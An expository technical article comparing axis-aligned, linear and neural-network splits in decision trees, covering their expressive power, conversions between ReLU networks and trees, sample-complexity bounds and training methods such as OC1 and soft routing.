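# Neural-network splits versus linear splits in decision trees: capacity, interpretability and verification

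## Decision trees and the questions their nodes can ask

A decision tree predicts an outcome by putting an input through a short series of tests. The input is a list of numbers, called features, such as a customer's age and bank balance. The output is a class, a number or an action. Each decision node applies one test, and the result determines which of two branches the input follows. A branch leads either to another decision node or to a leaf, which holds the output. Most trees in use test one feature at a time, but a node can also test a weighted sum of several features or run a small neural network. The choice of test affects how accurate the tree can be, what a person can learn by reading it, and which of its properties a computer can prove.

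*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) raises the question of whether putting networks at the nodes would combine the readability of trees with the performance of neural networks on large datasets, such as those of images. It answers briefly that some "neural trees" beat gradient-boosted trees (large sums of ordinary trees) on tabular data but lose interpretability. This is a reasonable first answer, but it does not specify how much interpretability is lost, and "neural tree" refers to several quite different designs.

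### One path from root to leaf

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) gives a small example from simulated bank data. The first node, the root, checks whether a credit applicant already has a loan with the bank. If so, the tree denies the application. Otherwise, a second node compares the applicant's balance with 10,354.5, and a lower balance leads to denial. The last node compares the applicant's age with 26.5, and the tree approves older applicants and denies the rest. A 30-year-old with no loan and a balance of 12,000 therefore reaches the "approve" leaf after three checks.

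In a hard binary tree, every internal node has two branches, and every input follows exactly one path from the root to a leaf. Prediction therefore takes little compute. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests per input.

Each node can be viewed as computing a score and then checking only which side of a threshold it falls on. *Hierarchical Retrieval at Scale* (2025), which describes a tree for searching document collections, treats the scoring function as replaceable and mainly requires it to output a single number. Axis-aligned, linear and neural splits differ in how they compute that number.

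### Three kinds of split

An **axis-aligned split** tests one feature against a threshold: x1 ≥ t. All three nodes in the bank example are of this kind.

A **linear split** tests whether w·x + b ≥ 0, where w·x is the weighted sum w1x1 + w2x2 + … over all the features. A bank could use the test 0.001 × balance + 0.2 × age − 15 ≥ 0, which lets a large balance make up for youth. A 20-year-old with 12,000 scores 12 + 4 − 15 = 1 and passes, while a 30-year-old with 8,000 scores −1 and fails. If every weight but one is zero, the split is axis-aligned. Researchers usually call linear splits "oblique". Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg, in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, preferred that word to "multivariate" because "multivariate" also covers tests with curved boundaries.

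A **neural split** tests whether f(x) ≥ 0, where f is a neural network. The most relevant networks here are ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) gives the function for a network with one hidden layer as W2 relu(W1x + b1) + b2, where the matrix W1 holds the weights of the hidden units and W2 combines their outputs. Deeper networks repeat the hidden-layer computation.

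A network with two features and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x) = relu(x1) + relu(x2) − 1

For the input (2, −6), the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so f = 1 and the input passes. For (−2, −2), both units output 0, so f = −1 and the input fails. Each unit is either on (its sum is positive) or off, so the two units together have four cases.

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | f(x) equals | The test passes where |
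|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 | nowhere |
| on | off | x1 − 1 | x1 ≥ 1 |
| off | on | x2 − 1 | x2 ≥ 1 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 − 1 | x1 + x2 ≥ 1 |

The activation pattern records which units are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, f is an ordinary weighted sum. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that, for networks of any depth, the inputs that share a pattern fill a convex polyhedron, the network is linear on it, and one inequality per hidden unit is enough to describe it. A convex polyhedron is a flat-sided region that contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

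A network with h hidden units has 2^h conceivable patterns of units switched on or off, but geometry often rules out most of them, which limits the number of such pieces. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example with two features and 20 hidden units in one layer. It has 1,048,576 conceivable patterns but only 91 pieces within the square of inputs considered. With two features, each unit in a single hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line, and 20 lines cut a plane into at most 211 parts. With 20 or more features, all 1,048,576 patterns can occur.

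Neural splits include linear ones as a special case. Two hidden units are enough to copy any linear split, since w·x + b equals relu(w·x + b) − relu(−w·x − b). *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* points out that a count of activation patterns can overstate how nonlinear a function is. The copied split is an example, because it has two activation patterns with the same linear function on both.

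### The region behind each leaf

A leaf region is the set of inputs that reach a given leaf. It is the intersection of the sets of inputs that satisfy each branch condition on the path from the root to that leaf.

With axis-aligned splits, the overlap is a box with sides parallel to the feature axes (Kumar, 2026, *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*). The box may be unbounded in some directions, like the "approve" region of the bank tree, which covers customers with no existing loan, a balance of at least 10,354.5 and an age above 26.5. With linear splits, each test keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary at any angle, so the overlap is a convex polyhedron with at most as many sides as there are tests on the path. Murthy and colleagues illustrate that an axis-aligned tree needs a staircase of small steps to approximate a slanted boundary that one linear split captures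 exactly.

Neural splits can produce regions that are not convex. In the hand-made network above, (2, −6) and (−6, 2) both pass the test, but their midpoint (−2, −2) fails it. The passing side consists of three convex pieces, one for each row of the table in which the test can pass, and together they wrap around a corner. A region can also have a hole. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) shows a small network that separates a disc from the ring around it, so the region containing the ring surrounds the disc.

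The region of a leaf below several neural nodes is made up of pieces, each defined by a combination of activation patterns at those nodes. To list the pieces, one has to take each combination, write down its inequalities, and check whether any input satisfies them all. Two nodes with 20 hidden units each give 2^40 possible combinations, about a trillion. Many, perhaps nearly all, will be empty, but one still has to verify that. By contrast, two inequalities completely describe the region of a leaf below two linear nodes.

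### Hard and soft routing

All of this assumes a hard tree. In a soft tree, each node sends a share of the input down each branch. Marton writes the share as S(w·x + b), where S is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along its path, and the tree's output is the weighted average of all the leaves. *Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (Möller, Norlander and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tree that predicts whether someone will call the police. The probabilities are 0.3 for no burglary, 0.1 for an earthquake and 0.9 for an alarm, so the leaf for that combination gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. Soft trees are popular because their output changes smoothly with their parameters, which makes them easy to train. But every input passes through every node, so the leaves no longer have separate regions.

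A common compromise is to train a soft tree but use it as a hard one, following the more likely branch at each node. Li, Song and colleagues (2022), in a survey of neural trees, warn that this reduces accuracy somewhat and can miss the most likely leaf. Suppose the root sends 0.6 of an input's weight left and 0.4 right. The left node splits its share evenly, so each of its leaves gets 0.3. The right node sends nine tenths of its share to one leaf, which gets 0.36. The hard tree goes left at the root and misses that leaf. Because the hard tree is a different function from the soft one, accuracy scores and proofs for one don't carry over to the other.

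### Where the network sits

A neural network can appear at a tree's decision nodes, at its leaves, or before the tree. Only a network at a decision node is a neural split. *DecisioNet* (2022) uses neural splits. At each branching point, a small network outputs a single binary value, and the input follows only the corresponding branch.

In *Learning a Tree of Neural Nets*, Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán put neural networks at the leaves and use linear splits on the raw input, such as the pixels of an image, at the decision nodes. The leaf regions are therefore still convex polyhedra. A reader can, at least in principle, follow an input's route to a leaf, but the network that processes it there is a black box.

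In the remaining arrangement, a network first turns the raw input into new features, and the tree splits on those. *Adaptive Neural Trees* (Tanno, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2018) describes the neural decision forest, an influential image classifier from 2015, as having linear nodes preceded by nearly all of GoogLeNet, a large image network. A test that is linear in the learned features is not linear in the pixels, and its boundary in the space of images can bend as much as that of any neural split. Whether such a tree is as interpretable as a linear one depends on whether the learned features mean anything to the reader. Adaptive neural trees themselves allow networks at the nodes ("routers"), on the branches ("transformers") and at the leaves ("solvers").

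The names used in the literature do not reliably indicate what kind of test a tree's nodes apply. Li and colleagues count as neural trees even ordinary trees that imitate a trained network, and networks that use a hierarchy of classes but have no decision branches. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) applies "neural decision tree" to an ordinary tree rewritten as a network, in which the first hidden layer computes the node tests and the second identifies the leaf. That rewriting alone does not give any node a richer test. Sources can also disagree about a single model. Tanno and colleagues place Frosst and Hinton's 2017 soft tree among those with multilayer or convolutional networks in their routers, whereas Marton correctly describes its splits as a sigmoid of a weighted sum, which makes them linear splits in soft form. The safest way to classify a design is to check the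 formula at its nodes and the inputs to that formula.

### From CART to networks at the nodes

Decision trees have been used for classification since the 1960s. The 1984 book on classification and regression trees by Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone, known as CART, helped to found the modern field and, according to Murthy and colleagues, contained the first algorithm for linear splits. *Deciding How to Decide* (2017) traces the combination of networks and trees to work by Utgoff in 1989 and by Sirat and Nadal in 1990. Jordan and Jacobs (1991) had networks compete to divide the input space into nested regions, a precursor of today's soft trees. Guo and Gelfand (1992), in *Classification Trees with Neural Network Feature Extraction*, put small multilayer networks at the decision nodes of a binary tree to classify waveforms and handwritten characters. Murthy and colleagues published their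 improved method for linear splits in 1994, so neural and linear splits developed over the same period. Rota Bulò and Kontschieder returned to multilayer networks as split functions in 2014, and the trees of Möller and colleagues can have nodes where networks recognize the ranks of two playing cards from images and a logical rule compares them.

### Accuracy, interpretability and verification

Accuracy is the share of inputs outside the training data for which the tree gives the right output. For trees that output a number, the size of the error is used instead, and for trees that control a system, the reward is used. One neural node can have more parameters than an entire axis-aligned tree, so comparing accuracy means little without the sizes of the models.

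Interpretability is how much a person who reads the tree can correctly say about why an input reached its leaf and what change would have sent it to a different one. Kumar defines it more narrowly, as the geometric simplicity of the decision boundaries. This definition makes it possible to prove theorems, but it doesn't cover whether the features make sense to anyone.

Verification proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in a stated set, whereas testing checks only samples. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives examples of such properties for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. There are four safety specifications for each of 45 networks, making 180 queries, and further queries about local robustness, which ask whether any sufficiently small change to an input can alter the output. In a hard tree with constant outputs, answering such a query means checking whether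 the stated set of inputs overlaps the region of any leaf with a forbidden output. If the set is a convex polyhedron, linear splits require one linear program per leaf, a standard problem that computers solve quickly, whereas neural splits may require one for every piece of each leaf's region.

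## What a neural split can represent that a linear split cannot

A linear split has one flat boundary, so a single neural split can obviously do more than a single linear one. A fairer comparison sets one neural split against a whole tree of linear splits. One example has an exact answer: the class of inputs with

|x1| + |x2| + … + |xn| ≤ 1

With two features, these inputs form a square standing on one corner, and with three they form an octahedron. The general shape is called a cross-polytope. It is convex, so the example does not rely on the dents and holes that neural splits can produce.

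### Two features

Since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x), four hidden units are enough to pick out the square exactly:

f(x) = 1 − relu(x1) − relu(−x1) − relu(x2) − relu(−x2) ≥ 0

For the input (0.3, −0.5), the units output 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.5, so f = 0.2 and the input passes. The input (0.8, 0.4) fails because f = −0.2.

A tree of linear splits can check the four edges of the square one after another:

1. x1 + x2 ≤ 1
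2. x1 − x2 ≤ 1
3. −x1 + x2 ≤ 1
4. −x1 − x2 ≤ 1

An input that fails any test goes straight to an "outside" leaf, and an input that passes all four reaches the "inside" leaf. The input (0.8, 0.4) fails the first test with a sum of 1.2. The input (0.3, −0.5) passes all four tests, with values of −0.2, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.2.

Three splits are not enough. Suppose a tree classified every input correctly without a split along the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The line of any other split meets that edge in at most one point, so some point on the edge lies on none of the tree's lines. A small enough circle around that point also avoids every line. All the inputs in the circle then fall on the same side of every split and reach the same leaf. But some of them lie inside the square and some outside, so the tree gets some of them wrong. The same argument applies to the other three edges, and the four edges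 lie on four different lines, so the tree needs a separate split for each edge.

### Any number of features

The argument carries over to n features. A vector s = (s1, …, sn) assigns a sign, +1 or −1, to each feature. For each s, the cross-polytope has one flat face, which lies on the hyperplane s·x = 1, so it has 2^n faces in total.

Each face has n − 1 dimensions, and any hyperplane other than the face's own meets it in a set of at most n − 2 dimensions. Finitely many such sets cannot cover the face. If no split lay on the face's own hyperplane, some point of the face would therefore lie off every split, and the small-circle argument (now with a small ball) would apply. So each face's hyperplane must be one of the splits. Different sign choices give different hyperplanes, and each node has only one, so the tree needs at least 2^n splits.

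A chain of 2^n linear splits is also enough, with each split testing s·x ≤ 1 for one sign vector s. The largest value of s·x over all s is |x1| + … + |xn|, so an input belongs to the class if and only if it passes every test. The minimum is therefore exactly 2^n linear splits, whereas one neural split with 2n hidden units is enough.

The network has 2n² + 4n + 1 parameters, because each of its 2n hidden units has n input weights, a bias and an output weight, and the output has its own bias. Each linear split has n weights and a threshold.

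| Features | Hidden units | Network parameters | Linear splits | Tree parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 31 | 8 | 32 |
| 10 | 20 | 241 | 1,024 | 11,264 |
| 20 | 40 | 881 | 1,048,576 | 22,020,096 |

With two features, the tree has fewer parameters than the network, but with ten it has 47 times as many. Of the 241 parameters in the ten-feature network, 200 are zero.

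An input can go through far fewer tests than the tree has splits. In the chain, an input inside the class has to pass all 1,024 tests. A bushier tree first tests the sign of each feature, then checks only the face for that combination of signs. This tree has 2,047 splits, but each input goes through only 11 of them. However, it divides the class among 1,024 leaves, while the chain keeps it in one.

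### Does the gap survive approximation?

The proof requires the tree to classify every input correctly, which is more than most applications need. With ten features, the cross-polytope fills only one part in 3,628,800 of the cube in which every feature lies between −1 and 1, so a tree with no splits that always predicts "outside" is almost never wrong on inputs drawn uniformly from that cube.

More balanced data make the task harder, but a tree that only has to be roughly right can still use fewer splits than the exponential number needed for exact representation. Suppose half the inputs lie outside the class and flipping the sign of any feature leaves the data distribution unchanged. Removing 102 of the 1,024 tests from the chain makes the tree misclassify only outside inputs with one of those 102 sign combinations, so accuracy falls by at most five percentage points.

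Even approximating a deep network's split can take many linear splits. The function T(x) = 2relu(x) − 4relu(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T ten times in succession gives a sawtooth with 512 teeth that crosses the value 1/2 at 1,024 points. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each, again 20 units in total, computes this sawtooth. With only one feature, a linear split is a threshold, and a tree needs one at every crossing to separate the inputs where the sawtooth is above 1/2 from those where it is below. If inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tree with 100 thresholds classifies at most 55% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

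This is a simple case of a known benefit of depth. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) summarizes a theorem by Telgarsky (2016) that some ReLU networks with L layers and about L units cannot be approximated by networks with on the order of L^(1/3) layers unless those networks have at least on the order of 2^(L^(1/3)) units. The sawtooth proves that the gap can be large even for approximate answers, but it is weak evidence about ordinary data, because it is hard to think of a table of customer or patient records in which the right answer flips a thousand times along one feature.

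### Turning a network into a tree

For any ReLU network, a tree of linear splits can compute the same function by branching on whether each unit is on or off. The tree tests the units in an order where each one depends only on the features and on earlier units. The first unit computes a weighted sum of the features, so testing whether it is on is a linear split. Its output equals that sum on the "on" branch and zero on the "off" branch. The second unit's sum therefore becomes a weighted sum of the features, with weights that depend on the branch, and testing whether that unit is on is also a linear split. The same reasoning applies to every later unit.

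*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) gives an example with two units. The first unit is on where x1 − x2 + 1 ≥ 0. The second unit's sum is −4x1 + x2 + 4 where the first is off and −3x2 + 8 where it is on. These sums differ by 4(x1 − x2 + 1), which is the first unit's output times the weight connecting it to the second.

Lee and Jaakkola prove the equivalence for what they call locally constant networks, whose output depends only on the activation pattern. Such a network with M units becomes a tree of depth M with 2^M leaves, and every tree of linear splits can be written as a locally constant network. Orfanos (2023) proves the equivalence for ordinary ReLU networks in *Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* and uses the conversion for controllers. The leaves then hold linear functions of the input instead of constants, and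 a classifier must also test the sign of the leaf's function.

In Orfanos's worked example, a network with three hidden units receives the input (0.5, −0.5). The units' sums are −1.35, −0.3 and 1.75, so the input follows the path off, off, on through the tree. Along that path the network reduces to 1.2x1 − 0.12x2 + 2.84, which equals 3.5 for this input and matches the network's output.

The conversion turns one neural split with h hidden units into up to 2^h − 1 unit tests and 2^h final tests. For the cross-polytope with ten features and 20 units, that comes to 2,097,151 splits. But relu(x1) and relu(−x1) are never on together, so half of the 20 unit tests on each path are redundant. Removing them leaves 2,047 splits, which form the bushy tree described above. If the neural split has other nodes below it, the conversion must also copy those nodes to the end of every path, so the growth multiplies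 down the tree.

The converted tree is often smaller than these maximums. Orfanos notes, as do Lee and Jaakkola, that trained networks show far fewer activation patterns than are conceivable, and Orfanos proposes deleting the paths that no input follows. But a tree pruned using sample inputs is an approximation, since another input may follow a deleted path. The geometric limit described earlier is firmer, and it means that an exponential number of pieces requires either many features or many layers.

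The converted tree is also highly redundant. Ten units over ten features, each connected to all the earlier units, have 155 weights and biases. The tree they produce can have 1,023 splits with 11,253 parameters, all computed from those 155 numbers. Lee and Jaakkola show that if the paths to two nodes at the same depth differ in only one decision, the nodes' weights differ by a multiple of the weights used for that decision. Most trees of depth ten lack this structure, so no network with ten units can produce them. To represent an arbitrary tree, Lee and Jaakkola use one unit per split.

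### Turning a tree into a network

The opposite conversion, from a tree to a network, needs few units. *Neural Random Forests* (Biau, Scornet and Welbl, 2016) shows that a tree with K leaves can be written exactly as a network with two hidden layers, of K − 1 and K units. Each unit outputs +1 or −1 depending on which side of a threshold its weighted sum falls.

The bank tree from the previous section has three splits and four leaves, so its network has three units for the splits followed by four for the leaves. Each leaf unit receives only the outputs of the splits on the path to its leaf, with weight +1 or −1 depending on which branch the path takes. Its bias is one half minus the length of the path. For the "approve" leaf, if all three outputs match the path, the sum is 3 − 3 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the unit outputs +1. If one differs, the sum is 1 − 3 + 0.5 = −1.5 and the unit outputs −1. The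 final layer outputs the value of the one active leaf.

Biau and colleagues describe the construction for axis-aligned splits, but a first-layer unit can also hold the weights of a linear split. They use the construction to give a network a good starting point, then replace the thresholds with smooth curves and continue training, after which the network no longer computes the same function as the tree. The network is also less efficient than the tree. For a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, the network evaluates 2,047 units for every input, whereas the tree performs ten tests.

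A single neural split with ReLU units can also represent an entire two-class tree of linear splits. Each "yes" leaf gets a score equal to the smallest margin by which an input satisfies the tests on its path, with failed tests counted as negative margins. The largest score is at least zero for inputs that the tree classifies as "yes" and negative for the rest, except possibly for inputs exactly on a split's boundary. ReLU units can compute these maximums and minimums because max(a, b) = a + relu(b − a).

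Trees of linear splits can express every class that trees with ReLU-network splits can, but neural splits can express some classes with far fewer parameters. Converting a tree to a network takes about two threshold units per leaf, while converting a network to a tree can take a number of splits exponential in the number of units. The equivalence holds because ReLU networks are piecewise linear. A network with smooth units can have a circle as its boundary, which a finite tree of linear splits can only approximate.

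### Boxes and shallow networks

Trees can also represent functions that a ReLU network can only approximate. A tree's output can jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a leaf region, but a ReLU network is continuous, so it can only climb steeply. With one feature x, relu(x/ε) − relu(x/ε − 1) climbs from 0 to 1 over an interval of width ε. Its slope changes by 1/ε at each end, so halving the width doubles both the slope and the weights on x.

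Kumar turns this into a theorem about networks with one hidden layer. The theorem uses the Radon total variation, a norm that equals the smallest total weight with which an infinitely wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network can represent a function. Kumar proves that, for any number of features, this norm is infinite for a function that equals 1 inside a bounded axis-aligned box, or a finite union of such boxes, and 0 outside. One-hidden-layer networks whose norm stays under a fixed limit therefore cannot approximate such a function to arbitrary accuracy, however wide they are. Greater accuracy eventually requires more layers or ever larger weights.

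Kumar finds that, with two or more features, softening each hard test into a ramp, or into a sigmoid in a tree with at least two splits, generally leaves the norm infinite. Blurring the whole function with a Gaussian makes the norm finite, but Kumar's bound on it grows exponentially with the number of features.

These results concern the network's output value, but a neural split uses only its sign. Kumar proves that a smooth score with finite norm can recover a box exactly by accepting the inputs whose score is at least 1. An ordinary ReLU network can also recover a box exactly. For the box with ℓj ≤ xj ≤ uj for each feature j, let f be minus the sum of relu(ℓj − xj) + relu(xj − uj) over all features. Inside the box, every unit outputs 0, so f = 0 and the input passes. Outside it, at least one unit is positive, so f is negative. For n features, the network has 2n units with weights of size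 1. An axis-aligned tree needs 2n splits for the same box, one per face, so neither kind of split has a large advantage on boxes.

These exact recoveries are fragile, however, because the score equals the cutoff everywhere inside the box and never exceeds it. Raising the cutoff by any amount therefore rejects every input. Training is unlikely to produce such a solution.

Kumar also trained one-hidden-layer networks on a box with five features. As the width increased from 8 to 256 units, an estimate of the norm based on the weights rose from 24.1 to 374.8. The ten-unit network just described has an estimated norm of only 10 by the same measure. This difference is expected because Kumar trained the networks to match the labels as numerical values, which the theorem shows requires a large norm. The experiment is therefore more relevant to distillation, where a network might have to reproduce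 a tree's output values, than to a node that only sends inputs left or right.

### What trees of linear splits can learn from data

Even when a small tree or network can solve a problem, it may be hard to find from a limited number of examples. Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski (2023), in *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries*, study how quickly the expected squared error of a tree with linear splits falls as the number of training examples, m, grows. Their trees predict numbers, and the split at each node is the one that most reduces the squared error there.

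The targets they consider are sums of the form g1(a1·x) + g2(a2·x) + …, in which each term varies along only one direction. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is a sum of this kind. The size of a target, V, is the total amount by which its terms rise and fall. For a tree of depth K, their bound on the error has three parts:

- the distance between the true function and the nearest such sum
- a term proportional to V²/K, which shrinks as the tree gets deeper
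- a term proportional to 2^K × n/m, apart from logarithms, for estimating the values of up to 2^K leaves from m examples

The third part doubles with every level, so K can grow only about as fast as log m. The second part then shrinks like 1/log m, which is the general rate that Cattaneo and colleagues obtain. This is very slow, because halving the error requires squaring the number of examples, for example from a thousand to a million. Barron proved in 1994 that the corresponding rate for neural networks is the square root of (n log m)/m, so halving the error requires only a little more than four times as much data.

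Even the slow rate holds only if V stays bounded, extreme values of the output are exponentially rare, and the number of features grows more slowly than the number of examples. The search at each node must also have a reasonable chance of finding a split within a constant factor of the best one.

The general bound is weak for the score |x1| + … + |x10|. With each feature between −1 and 1, each term falls by 1 and then rises by 1, so V is 20. Even with a perfect search at each node, the second part of the bound is 800/K, where K is the depth. For evenly spread inputs, always predicting the mean gives a squared error of 0.83, and the bound is higher than that until the depth exceeds 960. Actual trees may do much better than the bound, and Cattaneo and colleagues say it is unclear whether the logarithmic rate is the best possible.

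They also prove a faster rate and use it to support their claim that trees with linear splits can be about as accurate as neural networks. For bounded outputs, the rate is ((n log m)/m)^(2/(2+q)), where q is a number above 2 that describes how much the target still varies within the leaves. The proof assumes that the sum over leaves of this remaining variation, with each leaf's variation raised to the power q, stays bounded on average however deep the tree becomes. It also assumes that no leaf holds far more than its share of the examples and that each node uses the best possible linear split.

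With q close to 2, the rate matches the one for networks, but for smooth targets Cattaneo and colleagues expect only that q is no greater than the number of features. If q is 10, halving the error takes about 64 times as much data. The result also requires the best possible split, which is NP-hard to find. For 1,000 examples with ten features, an exhaustive search involves about 3 × 10^26 candidates, compared with 10,000 for axis-aligned splits. The result gives good reason to doubt that trees must always be less accurate than networks, but it doesn't establish that trees trained in practice will match them.

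For future work, Cattaneo and colleagues suggest an extension to neural splits, in which each node splits on a weighted sum of a hidden layer's outputs. The targets can then include networks with two hidden layers.

### What larger nodes cost in data

More capacity in each node also makes it easier to fit chance patterns in the training data. The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class of models can label in every possible way using two labels. For linear splits on n features, it is n + 1. With two features, for example, a line can produce all eight labelings of three points that are not collinear, but no set of four points allows all sixteen.

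Bartlett and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers is at most on the order of W × L × log W, and that some networks nearly reach this bound. The VC dimension can therefore be much larger than the number of parameters. For a neural split with ten features and 20 hidden units, their formula with explicit constants gives an upper limit of about 4,930, compared with exactly 11 for a linear split on the same features.

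A tree's capacity also depends on its number of nodes. For axis-aligned trees of depth d on n features, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives an upper bound of 10 × 2^d × (d + log2 n), so extra features add little. For soft trees with linear splits, *On multivariate randomized classification trees* (2021) proves a lower bound of 2^(d−1) × (n − d + 3) for depths from 3 to n + 2, which is 1,536 for ten features and depth ten. A large tree of simple nodes can therefore also have a large capacity, and replacing it with a single neural split does not necessarily require more data.

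Golea, Bartlett and colleagues, in *Generalization in decision trees and DNF*, provide a way to compare the two options. For a tree that classifies all its m training examples correctly, they show that with high probability the error on new inputs is at most a constant times the square root of

(effective leaves × VC dimension of one node's test) / m

apart from logarithmic factors. The effective number of leaves equals the actual number when the examples are spread evenly over the leaves, and it is lower when a few leaves hold most of them. According to this bound, the data needed grow in proportion to the product in brackets.

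In the cross-polytope example with ten features, suppose half the examples lie inside the class and the rest are spread evenly over the outside leaves of the chain. The chain has about 770 effective leaves, and multiplying by 11 gives about 8,500. The neural split has two leaves, and multiplying by 4,930 gives about 9,900. So although the network has 47 times fewer parameters, under the bound it has no advantage in data. With 20 features it does have an advantage, because the products are about 16.5 million for the linear splits and 41,000 for the neural split.

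These are upper limits, and either model might need far less data in practice. Golea and colleagues point to experiments in which a tree's error did not rise steadily with its size. Lee and Jaakkola report a related result for trees whose nodes share weights. On 41,127 molecules labelled for activity against HIV, these trees became more accurate on new molecules as depth increased, while trees from the other methods tested soon began to overfit. Lee and Jaakkola attribute this to the sharing, which lets the number of splits grow exponentially with depth while the number of separate weight vectors grows only linearly.

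## How trees with linear and neural splits are trained

Training can fail to find a small, accurate tree even when linear splits can represent one. Murthy and colleagues generated 2,000 examples with ten features each and divided them into two classes with a single hyperplane, so a tree with one linear split and two leaves classifies them all correctly. A basic search for linear splits instead produced trees that averaged 67 leaves and classified only 89.8% of new examples correctly.

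### Why good splits are hard to find

With n features, any n training examples determine a hyperplane, and tilting it slightly can divide those examples between its two sides in up to 2^n ways, which is why the exhaustive search over ten features described earlier has so many candidates. Heath proved in 1992 that finding the linear split that misclassifies the fewest examples is NP-hard, so a method that always finds it probably needs exponential time in the worst case. It is easier to minimize the total distance by which examples lie on the wrong side, which a linear program can do. But one distant outlier can then outweigh several examples near the boundary, so the resulting split may misclassify more examples than necessary. For whole trees, Murthy and colleagues infer from a result by Blum and Rivest that even deciding whether some tree with two linear splits fits a training set perfectly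 is NP-complete.

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. In a hard tree, a tiny change usually has no effect on the error. Suppose a node tests x1 ≥ 3, and the nearest training examples have x1 = 2.8 and x1 = 3.1. Moving the threshold to 3.01 changes no example's path, so the error stays the same and the gradient is zero. The error changes only when the threshold crosses an example, and then it jumps. A neural split has the same problem, because the tree uses only the sign of the network's output.

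### Growing the tree from the root

The oldest methods avoid gradients and build the tree greedily. They choose a split for the root that makes the two resulting groups of examples as pure as possible, meaning that each group comes mostly from one class. They then repeat this within each group and never revise an earlier split. OC1, the system of Murthy and colleagues, searches for a linear split at each node as follows:

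1. Start from the best axis-aligned split, which an exhaustive search can find.
2. Adjust one weight at a time while the others stay fixed, until no such change makes the groups purer.
3. Try up to five random directions in which all the weights change together. If one of them helps, go back to step 2.
4. Repeat the search from random hyperplanes, 20 times by default, and keep the best split found.

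Step 2 is easy because each example changes sides at one known value of the weight. In the test x1 + a·x2 ≥ 4, where a is the weight to adjust, the example (2, 4) passes once a reaches 0.5, (3, 1) at 1, and (1, 2) at 1.5. If the first two examples belong to one class and the third to another, any value of a between 1 and 1.5 separates them. With m examples, OC1 needs to try at most m − 1 values.

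On the ten-feature data, 20 restarts and up to 20 random jumps cut the average tree from 67 leaves to 13.9 and raised accuracy to 97.2%. OC1 examined about 30,000 hyperplanes per tree and still missed the single split that would have separated the classes. It found that split consistently only when Murthy and colleagues allowed 200 jumps. An older system, LMDT, trains a linear classifier at each node and came close to the ideal tree, averaging 2.2 leaves after examining about 9,000 hyperplanes. But on data where four parallel lines divided the classes into five bands, LMDT averaged 41.9 leaves and OC1 only 5.5. Training a classifier at each node works well when one split can separate the classes, but when the tree needs several splits, the class labels are a poor guide to which examples a node should send left.

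The gains were smaller on real data. OC1 was the most accurate of five methods on four of six datasets. It distinguished faint stars from galaxies with 95.0% accuracy using 13 leaves, compared with 94.0% using 29 leaves when Murthy and colleagues restricted it to axis-aligned splits.

Guo and Gelfand trained the small network at each node with a gradient-based method. This training requires a target branch for each example, so they combined it with a procedure that grouped the classes into two sets. Zharmagambetov and Carreira-Perpiñán classify this as a greedy method. A network can match a chosen grouping more closely than a hyperplane can, but a greedy method chooses the grouping before it creates the nodes below and cannot revise it later, even if another grouping would have made the later splits easier.

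### Training with soft routing

Soft trees avoid the zero gradient, because their output changes smoothly with their weights. Jordan and Jacobs (1991) trained their nested networks by gradient ascent on the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the correct outputs. Written out in full, the sigmoid share of an input that a node with a linear score sends to the right is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

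A soft split sends a fraction p = σ(w·x + b) of each input right and the rest left, where σ is the sigmoid function. In a tree with one node and leaf values L and R, the output is therefore (1 − p)L + pR, and its derivative with respect to b is p(1 − p)(R − L). When the score w·x + b is 0, p(1 − p) is 0.25, which gives a useful gradient. When the score is 10, p(1 − p) is about 0.000045, and the node barely learns from that input. Soft trees become harder to train as they approach hard ones because more inputs have scores far from 0.

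If a network f(x) replaces the linear score, the same calculation also gives the gradient for each of the network's weights. Soft routing therefore suits neural splits well, and adaptive neural trees use it. It also helps trees with simpler nodes. In *Soft Decision Trees*, İrsoy, Yıldız and Alpaydın (2012) added nodes as needed and trained them by gradient descent. On ten datasets, their soft trees were significantly more accurate than hard ones and had fewer nodes. *Soft regression trees* (2025) reports that soft trees were more accurate on average than those from Bertsimas and Dunn's mixed-integer method, which searches for the best possible hard tree.

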